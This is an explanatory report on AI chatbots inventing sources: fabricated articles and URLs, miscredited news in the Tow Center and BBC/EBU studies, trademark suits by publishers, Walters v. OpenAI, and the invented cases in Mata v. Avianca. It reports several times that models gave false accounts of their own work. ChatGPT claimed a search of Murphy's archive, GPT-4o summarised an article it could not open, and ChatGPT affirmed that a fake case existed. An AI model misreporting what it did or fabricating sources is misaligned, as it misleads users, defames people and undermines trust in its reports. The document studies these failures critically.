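Most assistants could search the web by 2025, but people still received references to news and blog articles that didn't exist. In June of that year Richard Murphy, a British accounting professor who writes the blog Tax Research UK, asked ChatGPT to find one of his old posts and ten others on the same theme, with full references and web addresses. Some of the titles didn't sound like his, so he checked three of them. None existed, though each came with a date and an address. Because he checked only titles he found suspicious, the result is weak evidence about the rest of the list.

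When Murphy asked about the missing posts, ChatGPT replied that "a thorough search" of his archives had found nothing. When he asked why it had cited them, it replied that it had generated plausible titles from his usual themes without checking them. This matches what researchers know about how models write references. But the explanation was also generated text, and neither it nor the supposed search could replace checking the archive, as Murphy had done.

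A much longer list of invented articles comes from a lawsuit that Robby Starbuck, an American conservative activist, filed against Google in October 2025. *Complaint* (Starbuck, 2025) alleges that Google's models falsely accused him of serious crimes and cited non-existent articles in support. The earliest examples are from December 2023, when Bard, Google's first chatbot, supplied links to supposed articles in the *Daily Beast* and the *New York Times*. Most of the others date from August to October 2025 and involve Gemini, Google's main assistant, and Gemma, a family of models that developers can download.

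One unusually complete reference credited the *Wall Street Journal* and its reporter Sarah Nassauer with an article dated November 29, 2023. Its headline began "Robbie Starbuck, a Rising Star in Conservative Media", misspelling Robby Starbuck's first name. According to the complaint, Google's AI also named ten journalists at nine news organisations who had supposedly reported on sexual allegations against him. Some of the links were dead, and one led to the general news page of Mediaite, a site that covers the media. Mediaite's *Lawsuit Accuses Google's AI of Fabricating News Articles That Never Existed* reported the case and listed Mediaite among the outlets, but did not mention any search of the site's own archive.

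An invented *Rolling Stone* article appears repeatedly in the complaint, with different contents nearly every time. Invented references usually change from one run to the next, but users can make one recur by asking about it. At least once, someone asked Gemma to elaborate on the article, and it added more false details. The complaint omits most of the prompts and doesn't specify whether search was on, so it is hard to tell how much of the repetition came from users' questions.

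These are allegations by someone seeking damages. Google first said they mostly concerned errors by Bard that it had addressed in 2023, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* (2025). That doesn't fit the complaint well, since all 22 statements Starbuck sued over date from August to October 2025. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the Delaware ruling that let the case proceed, Adams (2026) notes that Google does not contend that the statements were true, but makes no finding on the facts.

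Also in October 2025, Marsha Blackburn, a US senator from Tennessee, complained to Google about its Gemma model. When asked whether anyone had accused her of rape, the model fabricated an accusation, set it during a 1998 election campaign that it misdated to 1987, and added links to news articles. Blackburn (2025) wrote that the links led to error pages and unrelated stories, but did not name the outlets.

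The Center for Data Innovation's *What Senator Blackburn Gets Wrong About Google's AI* (2025) accepts that the accusation was invented but objects that Gemma is a tool for developers, not Google's consumer assistant. Gemma can't search the web unless a developer adds that ability, so it was probably answering from memory when it invented the accusation. The objection doesn't apply to Starbuck's examples from Gemini.

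Some articles that do exist quote people who don't. In a June 2026 post on Techdirt's *hallucinations* page, Josh Richman of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, listed five nonexistent EFF experts whom a site called News-USA Today had quoted within two months. A doubtful reader who searched for the articles would find them, and would have to ask the EFF whether the experts worked there.

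A model can also invent the contents of a real article. In 2024 Nilay Patel, editor of the technology site The Verge, gave ChatGPT the URL of one of his articles and asked for a summary. Willison explains in *Nilay Patel reports a hallucinated ChatGPT summary of his own article* that The Verge had blocked ChatGPT from opening its pages. The model, GPT-4o, made up a summary instead of reporting that it couldn't read the article. An archive search would not reveal this kind of error, because the article, its author and its URL were all real.

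## How AI search tools credit and link to news

A chatbot with web search can still credit a news story wrongly if it doesn't run a search, finds the wrong page, can't open the right one, or puts the wrong name or web address beside a claim.

Models differ greatly in how often they search. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, a study led from the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, tested four models on the same 1,000 prompts from real users. GPT-5.3-chat ran a search for 140 of the prompts, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran one for 825. They answered the rest from memory, even though search was available.

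When a model does search, it may find a copy of a story instead of the original. Portals such as Yahoo News republish newspaper articles under licence, other outlets rewrite them, and some sites copy them without permission. The tool may then credit the portal with the newspaper's reporting, or credit the newspaper with something that appears only in a rewritten version. Many publishers block AI companies' crawlers (programs that collect web pages), so a copy may be the only version the tool can open. If it finds no copy either, the model may answer from memory, as GPT-4o did with the Verge article.

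The link can be wrong even when the credit is correct. A model that generates a web address instead of copying it from the search results can produce one that never existed.

### Addresses built from a pattern

In June 2024, Andrew Deck of Nieman Lab, a Harvard site that covers journalism, asked ChatGPT for links to famous investigations by ten publications that had licensing deals with OpenAI, including the Associated Press, the *Financial Times*, the *Wall Street Journal*, *Le Monde* and the *Atlantic*. ChatGPT made up URLs for all ten. Deck had reported earlier that month that it did the same for *Business Insider*, another OpenAI partner. Most of the tests used GPT-4o, which could search the web.

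One of Deck's questions was about Books3, a database of copyrighted books that developers had used to train language models. ChatGPT correctly named the *Atlantic* and the reporter who broke the story. Its link followed the format of the magazine's addresses and had the right section, year and month, but the part specific to the article was wrong. It had "books3-dataset-ai-copyright-infringement" and the number 675324, while the address of one of the real articles has "books3-database-generative-ai-training-copyright-infringement" and 675363.

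That false address redirected to a different *Atlantic* technology story from the same month, probably because the site finds articles by their number. In another test, ChatGPT dated a 2019 *Atlantic* investigation of a film director to 2014, and the link it gave opened a 2014 story about Boko Haram, the Nigerian militant group.

ChatGPT was much better at naming outlets than at linking to them. In almost every test, it named the publication that broke the story. Its first links often went to other outlets' accounts, and most of those links worked. Links were most likely to fail when Deck then asked for the original report. This suggests that the model made up a URL when its search had not returned one, though OpenAI declined to explain how ChatGPT produced its links.

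Deck chose the examples and did not calculate an error rate, so the test shows that ChatGPT invented web addresses in 2024 but not how often. OpenAI said the linking features it had promised in its contracts were still in development. It did not answer questions about the invented links.

Rao and colleagues, whose link checks found that 3% to 13% of addresses had probably never existed, also ran a larger test on three newer models with search. They collected 168,021 links from answers to questions that experts in 32 fields had written. The share of dead links, including real pages that had gone offline, was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Questions about journalism had some of the lowest rates, but they were about the field, not particular news stories.

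Giving a model a tool to test its own links helps only if the model acts on the results. GPT-5-nano, a small model, kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged. Even with the better models, the tool could not classify 10% to 20% of the links, partly because some sites use paywalls or block automated visitors. Many newspapers do one or both, so their links are probably harder than average to check this way.

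### The Tow Center test

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, reports the best-known test of how AI search tools credit news. Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University ran the test in February 2025. They chose 20 publishers with different attitudes to AI, including some that allowed AI crawlers, some that blocked them, some that had deals with AI companies and some that were suing AI companies.

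The team picked ten articles at random from each publisher and selected a passage from each by hand. They used only passages that returned the original article in the first three results when pasted into Google. They then gave every passage to eight tools with live search and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, collecting 1,600 responses.

The team counted a response as correct only if the article, publisher and URL were all right. It labelled a response "partially incorrect" if some of these were right and others wrong. Separate labels covered responses that were right but incomplete, responses that were completely wrong, responses that gave no information, and cases where the publisher blocked the tool's crawler.

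Overall, the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. The table shows the main results from the article, which does not give the same figures for every tool.

| Tool | Result in February 2025, with search on |
| --- | --- |
| Perplexity | 37% wrong |
| Perplexity Pro | More right answers than the free version, but also more wrong ones |
| ChatGPT Search | 134 of 200 wrong (67%); expressed doubt 15 times and never declined |
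| DeepSeek Search | Credited the wrong source 115 times out of 200 |
| Copilot | Declined more questions than it answered |
| Grok 2 | Often linked to a publisher's homepage instead of the article |
| Grok 3 (beta) | 94% wrong; 154 of 200 links led to error pages |
| Gemini | One completely correct answer; more than half of answers had broken or invented links |

The 60% includes responses that gave the right headline with a dead link, as well as those that named the wrong newspaper, so it is not a rate of invented articles. Every passage came from a real article. Grok 3 gave about 188 wrong answers, and 154 of its links led to error pages. If each answer had one link, broken links alone could explain about four fifths of its errors. Columbia Journalism Review notes that Grok often invented an address for an article it had identified correctly, which makes the reference a corrupted citation.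 Some of the other wrong answers may have named headlines that no newspaper published, but the labels don't separate those from answers that named the wrong real article.

Some of the dead links may have been real addresses that had since changed, but Google could find all the original articles when the team chose the passages. A tool that had retrieved the right page should usually have had a working address for it.

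Publishers that blocked an AI tool's crawler still appeared in its answers. Perplexity Pro identified nearly a third of 90 passages from publishers that blocked it, and the free version identified all ten from *National Geographic*, which blocked its crawler and put the articles behind a paywall. The tools may have found the text quoted or copied elsewhere, or Perplexity may have ignored the block, which is a request that a crawler can ignore. *USA Today* blocked ChatGPT, but ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of a *USA Today* article. Copilot declined to answer most often, even though none of the 20 publishers blocked its crawler.

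Licensing deals did not guarantee correct credit either. *Time* had deals with OpenAI and Perplexity and was among the publishers the tools identified most accurately. Hearst, which owns the *San Francisco Chronicle*, also had a deal with OpenAI, but ChatGPT identified only one of ten *Chronicle* passages and gave no link for it. Perplexity Pro cited republished copies for three of the ten passages from its partner the *Texas Tribune*. Ten passages per publisher, each tried once on each tool, are too few to measure the effect of a deal. *Time*'s chief operating officer, Mark Howard, said the AI companies intended to present partners' work accurately but had not promised to be right every time.

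The team asked all the companies for comment. Only OpenAI and Microsoft replied, and neither addressed the error rates. OpenAI said it had worked with partners to make citations more accurate and would keep improving search. Microsoft said it respects publishers' instructions to crawlers.

Most of the tools answered when they should have declined, on a task that a normal search engine could do. The results don't show how often an ordinary reader would come across a false source, because few people use a chatbot to identify a passage they already have.

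### The BBC and European Broadcasting Union study

A larger study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, used ordinary questions about the news. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. From 24 May to 10 June 2025, they collected answers to the same 30 questions, such as "Who is the Pope?". Each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its own material where possible. Broadcasters that normally block AI crawlers lifted the blocks for the test, so it doesn't show how the assistants behave when they can't open a page.

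Journalists from the broadcasters scored 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They rated each answer as having no issues, some issues or significant issues on five criteria: accuracy, sourcing, separation of opinion from fact, opinion added by the assistant, and context. A significant accuracy issue meant that the answer could materially mislead a reader.

In all, 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers, compared with 20% for accuracy. Gemini accounted for much of this, with significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the combined rate was about 18%, based on the published counts.

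The sourcing score covers several faults, including miscitation and giving no link at all. Gemini provided no link to any specific page in 42% of its answers, which leaves the reader with nothing to check but isn't a false citation.

Gemini also often named one source and linked to another, or to none. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked about the causes of the Los Angeles fires, Gemini credited several statements to CBC News. None of its five links led to CBC, and the first went to NPR, an American broadcaster. The journalists found unsupported or uncheckable attributions of this kind in 54% of Gemini's answers and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's. The EBU and BBC suggest that Gemini may have been responding to the request to use a particular broadcaster's material. If so, the rate would probably be lower for questions without that request.

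Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT gave the Norwegian broadcaster NRK some invented links, and broadcasters in Belgium and Portugal also reported cases. Some of the invented addresses appeared to belong to the broadcasters' own websites. NRK worried that, on controversial subjects, readers might think it had removed an article without explanation. The study doesn't count invented links separately, so neither the 31% nor the 45% figure measures how often citations were fabricated.

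The assistants also attributed invented quotations to real articles. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with those quotations. When the BBC asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity gave quotations from a trade union leader and the city council and linked them to BBC articles. The articles exist, but the one cited for the council does not contain the quoted words, and Perplexity had reworded what the union leader said.

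The BBC had run a smaller study of the same four assistants in December 2024. Between the two rounds, the share of its answers with any significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. The share with significant sourcing problems fell from 27% to 10% for Copilot but stayed at about 47% for Gemini. The comparison uses 362 answers from the first round and 237 from the second. The first round also used paid versions of some assistants and probably had more questions about fast-moving stories, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

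Reuters was still seeking comment from the companies when the study appeared, according to The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*.

### Later evidence

Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, used chatbots as his source of news for a month in September 2025. He writes in J-Source's *I used AI chatbots as a source of news for a month* that Gemini credited a report of a school bus drivers' strike in Quebec to an outlet it called fake-example.ca. Neither the outlet nor the strike existed. School transport had stopped that day because of a technical problem with electric buses. Invented outlets are much rarer in the published examples than wrong links or wrong credits.

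It is unclear whether error rates have fallen since these tests. When the study came out, the EBU (2025) was looking for ways to repeat it regularly. But Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), published in July, still relied on the October 2025 figures. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), British fact-checkers scored several leading chatbots on 22 questions. Many of the answers were reliable, but the chatbots credited their sources inconsistently. The questions and scoring differ too much from the EBU's for a comparison to show a trend.

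A Canadian audit points to a different problem, missing credit. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) asked search-enabled models about 140 specific news articles. Of the responses, 52% linked to at least one Canadian site, but only 28% named a Canadian source in the text. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* also reports that some claims in chatbots' answers came from pages the search returned but the answer did not cite, so a reader who checked every link could still miss a claim's source.

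## Lawsuits over invented sources

Several publishers have sued AI companies for putting their names on text they did not write. Most of these claims are at an early stage, and in 2026 the *New York Times* dropped one of the best known. The radio host Mark Walters got further with a claim over an invented legal complaint, but OpenAI won that case in 2025.

### Why copyright doesn't fit

Most lawsuits against AI companies rely on copyright. The plaintiff has to show that it owns a valid copyright and that the defendant copied original parts of the work. If the *Guardian* never published an article, there is no work for it to own or for an AI company to copy. An invented article might borrow sentences from real ones, but a copyright claim would cover only those sentences, not the false attribution to the newspaper.

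Trademark law is a better fit because it protects names and logos as signs of where a product comes from. A publisher has two relevant claims under the Lanham Act, the main US trademark statute.

The first is false designation of origin, which means wrongly suggesting that a product comes from the trademark's owner or has its approval. Judge Colleen McMahon (2025) writes in *Decision and Order Denying Defendant's Partial Motion to Dismiss* that the publisher must show that it owns a valid trademark, that the defendant used it in commerce without consent, and that the use is likely to confuse consumers about who made or sponsored the product. The same test applies to ordinary infringement of a registered trademark.

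The second claim, dilution, protects only famous trademarks but doesn't require confusion. Perplexity, an AI search company that CNN has sued, explains the two forms of dilution in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Complaint* (2026). Blurring makes a famous name less distinctive, as "Buick aspirin" would. Tarnishment, the form that suits a newspaper credited with false stories, harms the name's reputation, typically by linking it to something shoddy. The statute exempts news reporting, noncommercial use and fair uses of a name.

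The fame requirement is an obstacle to dilution claims. Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* describes a December 2025 ruling on the media company Ziff Davis's dilution claim against OpenAI. The judge found that Ziff Davis had adequately alleged fame for its site Mashable, but not for CNET, PCMag or IGN. If CNET can fail this test, a local newspaper or specialist journal probably would too, and would have to rely on false designation.

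Neither claim requires proof that the company meant to deceive anyone, though a court may consider good faith when it decides whether confusion is likely.

### Advance Local Media v. Cohere

In February 2025, 14 publishers sued Cohere, a Canadian company that sells the Command family of language models, mainly to businesses. *News publishers win first round of copyright claim against AI start-up Cohere* (Tobitt, 2025) lists the publishers, which include Condé Nast, Forbes, the *Atlantic* and the *Guardian*.

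The publishers' allegations depend on whether retrieval was on. They say that with retrieval on, Command reproduced their real articles, including some from behind paywalls, so they sued for copyright infringement. They brought the trademark claims because, they allege, Command with retrieval off often answered requests for a particular article with invented text under the publisher's name. The requested article might well exist and only the text be false, as with ChatGPT's invented summary of the Verge article.

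Cohere asked McMahon to dismiss the trademark claims before either side had gathered evidence. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they could support a legal claim. In her ruling of 13 November 2025, McMahon therefore did not decide whether Command had invented articles or whether anyone had believed them.

Cohere argued, first, that it had not used the trademarks in commerce, because its customers pay for access to the model rather than for any particular answer, and each answer goes to one user. McMahon replied that the publishers alleged their trademarks appeared in a free online trial that Cohere offers to attract paying customers. She also found it plausible that the false credits would divert readers and subscriptions from the publishers. This reason is weaker, because some of the allegations she cites for it concern copies of real articles.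 A reader who gets a paywalled article free has less need to subscribe, but it is less obvious what a publisher loses when the article is invented.

Cohere also objected that the publishers had not named any confused customers. McMahon held that they didn't have to at this stage, since Cohere did not dispute that the trademarks in its outputs were indistinguishable from the registered ones. She added that the publishers had publicly licensed articles to other AI companies, which makes it easier for a user to mistake Cohere's text for a real article.

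The third defence was nominative fair use, which lets people use a trademark to refer to its owner's product. Cohere said it had used the publishers' names only to identify the article a user requested. The publishers answered that, by this logic, anyone could identify handbags as Chanel even if Chanel had not made them. McMahon agreed with them and called the allegations "a classic passing-off claim". She doubted that the defence applied but left the final decision for later.

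Cohere also argued that trademark law should not apply to "communicative products" such as text. A 2003 Supreme Court decision, *Dastar*, limits trademark claims against people who present someone else's work as their own. But McMahon pointed out that the publishers accused Cohere of the reverse, presenting its own text as theirs.

*Cited and Indicted* (2025), a note by the law firm Thompson Coburn, calls the refusal to dismiss the trademark claims the most novel part of the case. But the handbag comparison works best when the user receives a whole article under a newspaper's name. A fabricated citation alone, such as those the *Guardian* investigated in 2023, gives the user only a false statement that an article exists elsewhere. That is harder to describe as a mislabeled product, and McMahon did not have to decide whether trademark law covers it.

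ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that tracks AI copyright suits, still listed the case on its map *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos*, dated 29 August 2026.

### The New York Times and Daily News claims

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and the *Daily News* and several other newspapers later filed a similar suit. Both cases were mainly about copyright but included trademark dilution claims over inaccurate text that carried the newspapers' names. In April 2025, the federal court for the Southern District of New York held that the newspapers had plausibly alleged that their trademarks were famous. IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) reports that the court refused to dismiss the *Daily News* dilution claims.

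In June 2026 the *Times* asked to drop these claims "in the interest of judicial economy" in its *Response and Motion for Leave to File Third Amended Complaint* (2026). The *Daily News* group did the same, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Daily News plaintiffs follow New York Times' strategy in seeking to drop* (2026). In August Judge Sidney Stein dismissed both sets of claims "with prejudice", so the newspapers cannot bring them again. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026) quotes the order. Ziff Davis also dropped its dilution claims, but kept the right to bring such claims about some newer models, including GPT-5.

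OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* cites the August orders as a sign that the cases do not "hold up under scrutiny". That is misleading about the dilution claims, because the newspapers withdrew them and Stein never ruled on whether the false credits had harmed their names. The newspapers may have withdrawn the claims because they thought them weak, or because they wanted to concentrate on copyright, for which the *Times* seeks billions of dollars, according to The New York Times' *Redlined Third Amended Complaint* (2026).

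The *Times*, OpenAI and Microsoft all asked for summary judgment, a decision without a trial, in September 2026, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) covers training, web browsing and the removal of copyright notices, but not trademarks. The court had not ruled by 2 November, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). The ruling is unlikely to settle who is responsible for an invented *Times* article, whichever side wins.

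### Dow Jones and other claims against Perplexity

Dow Jones, which publishes the *Wall Street Journal*, and the publisher of the *New York Post* sued Perplexity in October 2024. They allege that its search tool made up text, including quotations, and credited it to their newspapers, according to Morris, Manning & Martin's *News Corp Sues Perplexity AI for Trademark Violations Tied to Misleading Hallucinations* (2024). They claim false designation of origin and trademark dilution.

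Perplexity first tried to end the case by arguing that the New York court had no authority over the company, or that the case belonged in California. Neither argument addressed the merits of those claims. Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2025) reports that the judge rejected both arguments in August 2025. The case was still on the August 2026 map, and the Dow Jones allegations remain unproven.

The *Times* also sued Perplexity, in December 2025. In May 2026, the *Times* and the *Chicago Tribune* were opposing an attempt to narrow their copyright and trademark claims, according to Law360's *The New York Times Company v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2025). CNN sued the same month. As an example of a false credit, it cited an answer that attributed to CNN nonsensical quotations from Mikel Arteta, the manager of the football club Arsenal.

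Perplexity replied in August that this was a single glitch and that the answer had warned that the quotations appeared garbled. It argued that a reasonable user would not think less of CNN. It also defended its general use of CNN's name, arguing that nobody can cite a CNN article without naming CNN and that a small link does not suggest CNN endorses the answer. The latter argument is convincing when the article exists and supports the answer, but it is much weaker when the answer credits CNN with something it never published. McMahon's reasoning about handbags would apply in that case.

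OpenAI faces these claims again in a newer suit by Encyclopaedia Britannica and Merriam-Webster, which alleges both false designation and dilution. Reed Smith's *Citation frustration part II* describes the suit and suggests that trademark may be a harder problem for developers than copyright. One reason to think so is that a licence can settle a dispute over the use of real articles but can't stop a model from inventing others.

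### Walters v. OpenAI

A person accused of a crime in an invented source would normally sue for defamation, a false statement that harms someone's reputation. In May 2023 a journalist, Fred Riehl, was writing about a real lawsuit and asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint, the document that sets out the plaintiff's case. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, ChatGPT answered that the complaint accused Walters, who hosts a nationally syndicated radio show about gun rights, of defrauding and embezzling funds from the Second Amendment Foundation, a real gun rights group. ChatGPT had invented the complaint it described. Walters was not a party to the lawsuit, and nobody had accused him of this.

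The Georgia court refused without explanation to dismiss the case in early 2024. After both sides had gathered evidence, Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment on 19 May 2025 for three independent reasons.

One ground for the decision was that the answer was not defamatory in context. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) quotes Cason as asking what "a reasonable reader" in the position of the journalist, Riehl, could have concluded. OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT sometimes gives inaccurate information, and Riehl admitted that he had not believed the answer, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025). The warnings affect how a reasonable reader would interpret the answer, and Riehl's disbelief meant that his opinion of Walters had not suffered. Cason relied on both, so the decision doesn't establish that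 a warning is enough when the reader believes the answer.

Another reason was that Walters could not prove fault. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) argued that he was a nationally known public figure. American law requires public figures to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Mealey's *OpenAI Escapes Radio Host's Claim That ChatGPT Defamed Him* (2025) reports that Walters could not meet this standard. The standard is hard to apply to a chatbot because no one at OpenAI reads an answer before the user does. The company knew that ChatGPT made errors, but not that it would make this one. Cason also found no proof of negligence, the lower standard that usually applies to private individuals. The remaining reason was that Walters had no damages to recover.

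Other courts don't have to follow this decision because it came from a single state trial court. The facts also favoured OpenAI, because Riehl was a sceptical journalist. An employer who asked a chatbot about a job applicant might believe the answer and reject the applicant, who could then point to a deceived reader and a loss.

The publishers could still lose despite the Cohere ruling, since Walters also survived a motion to dismiss and then lost on the evidence. But the publishers have less to prove in some respects. They don't need to show actual malice, and their false designation claim depends on whether consumers in general are likely to be confused, not whether one reader was. A prominent warning could still help the developer by making confusion less likely.

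### Whether developers should be liable

The best argument for liability is that only the developer can prevent false attributions. The publisher can't see the conversation, and the reader often can't check the source without the publisher's help. Developers can use retrieval and test links before showing them, which reduces some of these errors considerably. If developers aren't liable when they skip these steps, other people bear the consequences, including archive staff who search for articles that never existed.

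General warnings such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" are a poor safeguard because readers can't tell from them which of ten references is invented. Details such as a reporter's name and an exact date also make readers more likely to trust all ten. Developers add to the problem by promoting their products as reliable. Perplexity describes its answers as "fast, accurate, and verifiable" in the same brief where it argues that a false credit to CNN would not harm CNN.

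On the other side, a chatbot writes too many answers for anyone to check in advance, and many wrong ones harm nobody. The user chooses the question and decides what to do with the answer. When lawyers file fabricated citations, for example, courts penalise the lawyers. Liability for every false credit could also lead companies to name fewer sources or block whole subjects, as ChatGPT did with Jonathan Turley's name. Publishers would then lose correct credits too, many of which AI tools already leave out. Trademark law exists to stop confusion about who made a product. If it covered every false statement about what a newspaper had published, it could apply to a rival paper that misquoted the *Times*.

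Liability seems reasonable when a company sells a research tool that displays whole invented articles under real newspapers' names, especially if the company carries on after a publisher complains, but it seems excessive for a single wrong reference that a user checks and discards. Courts can already treat the two cases differently under the tests for confusion and fault.

The courts lack evidence of how often ordinary users receive invented articles and believe them. The publishers' investigators wrote the prompts behind the examples of copied articles in the Cohere case, so those examples are weak evidence of what happens in normal use. Better data came from the *Times* litigation, where OpenAI produced a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations. Its expert reported only 24 instances in which ChatGPT had repeated text from the plaintiffs' articles word for word. A similar search for invented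 articles might show how common they are, but the newspapers dropped the claims that would have given them a reason to run one.

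## Invented court decisions and how courts responded

Judges hold the person who filed a fabricated citation responsible, not the company that made the chatbot. The best-known example is Mata v. Avianca, which a federal court in New York decided on 22 June 2023. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) points to a ruling from eight days earlier about a plaintiff without a lawyer who had cited several non-existent cases. But in Mata, lawyers filed the false citations and kept defending them after their opponents reported that the cases could not be found.

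### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca replied that he had missed the two-year deadline set by the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the two-year period, and they needed earlier court decisions to support this.

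In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Castel describes how the lawyers got the invented cases. Steven Schwartz, who had practised for about 30 years, did the research. His firm's legal database gave him only limited access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he took to be "like a super search engine". It could not search the web when he used it. He first asked it to argue his point, and it cited no cases. He then asked for supporting case law, for "specific holdings" and for "more cases", and ChatGPT made them up. He worded these requests as if such cases existed, much like the request for five harassment scandals that produced the false story about Jonathan Turley.

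Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief and filed it on 1 March 2023. LoDuca had checked its style but not read any of the cases it cited. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court they could not find most of them. Judge P. Kevin Castel couldn't either, and in April he ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca filed what Schwartz gave him, which included excerpts of six decisions that ChatGPT had written. The table shows the three that ChatGPT attributed to federal courts.

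| Invented decision | Credited to | What the record shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, 925 F.3d 1339 | Judge Adalberto Jordan, Eleventh Circuit, 2019 | The citation belongs to J.D. v. Azar, from a different appeals court; the docket number belongs to Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General |
| Miller v. United Airlines, 174 F.3d 366 | Judge Barrington Parker, Second Circuit, 1999 | The citation belongs to Greenleaf v. Garlock, from the Third Circuit; the docket number belongs to Vitale v. First Fidelity |
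| Petersen v. Iran Air, 905 F. Supp. 2d 121 | Judge Reggie Walton, District of Columbia, 2012 | The citation belongs to United States v. ISS Marine Services, by Judge Beryl Howell; the docket number belongs to Cummins-Allison v. Kappos |

The invented decisions name real judges, and every citation and docket number has the right format and leads to a real but unrelated case, much as many invented DOIs lead to real papers on other subjects. The texts of the decisions are less convincing. Varghese starts as a claim by Susan Varghese over a death and turns into a claim by Anish Varghese, who was denied a seat on an overbooked flight. Petersen cites itself as precedent. Castel called the legal analysis in Varghese "gibberish", and the clerk of the Eleventh Circuit confirmed that the court had never issued the decision.

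People often remember the case because Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether the decisions were real. ChatGPT answered that Varghese "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main commercial legal databases. It is unclear when he asked. His affidavit of 25 May implied that he had asked before filing and had been misled. In a declaration of 6 June, he said that he had asked only after the court's order of 4 May, when he already suspected that Varghese was false. The check was worthless either way, because the model had no court records to consult. Schwartz also admitted that he had looked for the full decision himself and failed to find it.

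Because Castel had raised the question of penalties himself, he had to find "subjective bad faith", which is more than carelessness. Had Avianca asked for penalties, unreasonable conduct would have been enough, but the lawyers would first have had 21 days to withdraw the brief. Bad faith can include "conscious avoidance", which means knowing that something is very probably true and deliberately not confirming it. Schwartz knew that neither his opponents nor the judge could find the cases, but he didn't disclose that his own search had failed. He also claimed that ChatGPT had only supplemented his research, when it had supplied nearly all of it. LoDuca swore to an affidavit he knew nothing about and told the court he needed more time because he was on vacation, when it was Schwartz who was away.

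The decision doesn't establish that citing an invented case is in itself bad faith. Castel wrote that poor research alone would have been merely unreasonable, and that the record "would look quite different" if the lawyers had admitted the problem in March or April.

Castel imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on the two lawyers and their firm. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion, enclosing the ruling and the opinion. He did not require an apology, because "a compelled apology is not a sincere apology". He considered whether the lawyers had committed the crime of forging a federal judge's signature. He decided that they had not, since the opinions carried no signature or seal, but wrote that the opinions raised similar concerns. By ordering the letters, Castel treated the judges as victims of the false attribution, whereas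 most later decisions deal only with the harm to the court and the other side.

False citations spread easily, even among people who know about them. The lawyers' own counsel mistakenly listed three of the invented cases among the authorities in the first version of their brief.

### Counting the cases

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started a database of such decisions in April 2025 because he could find little information about how common they were. It had 149 entries by 9 June 2025. On 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives a total of 2,334 on 23 November.

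The database covers decisions, not filings, and normally includes a decision only if the court or tribunal found or implied that someone relied on material invented by AI, and discussed this in more than a passing remark. An opponent's allegation is not enough, though Charlotin includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, and calls this a judgment call. Many entries concern false quotations from real cases or real cases that do not support the argument, so the total is not a count of invented decisions.

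The most common entry in the database's column for the AI tool is "Implied", which seems to mean that the court's wording or the errors suggest AI use but nobody has identified a program. In Suday v. Suday, for instance, a Texas appeals court could find almost none of the cases cited in a brief and suggested that the writer had used an AI tool. By Vaquill's count, 321 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers have this label, 145 are marked "Unidentified" and 117 name a tool, most often ChatGPT. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) also reports that offenders mostly used chatbots. The evidence of AI use is often circumstantial, as it is for faulty references in science, but it is stronger in court filings because judges can question the person who filed the document.

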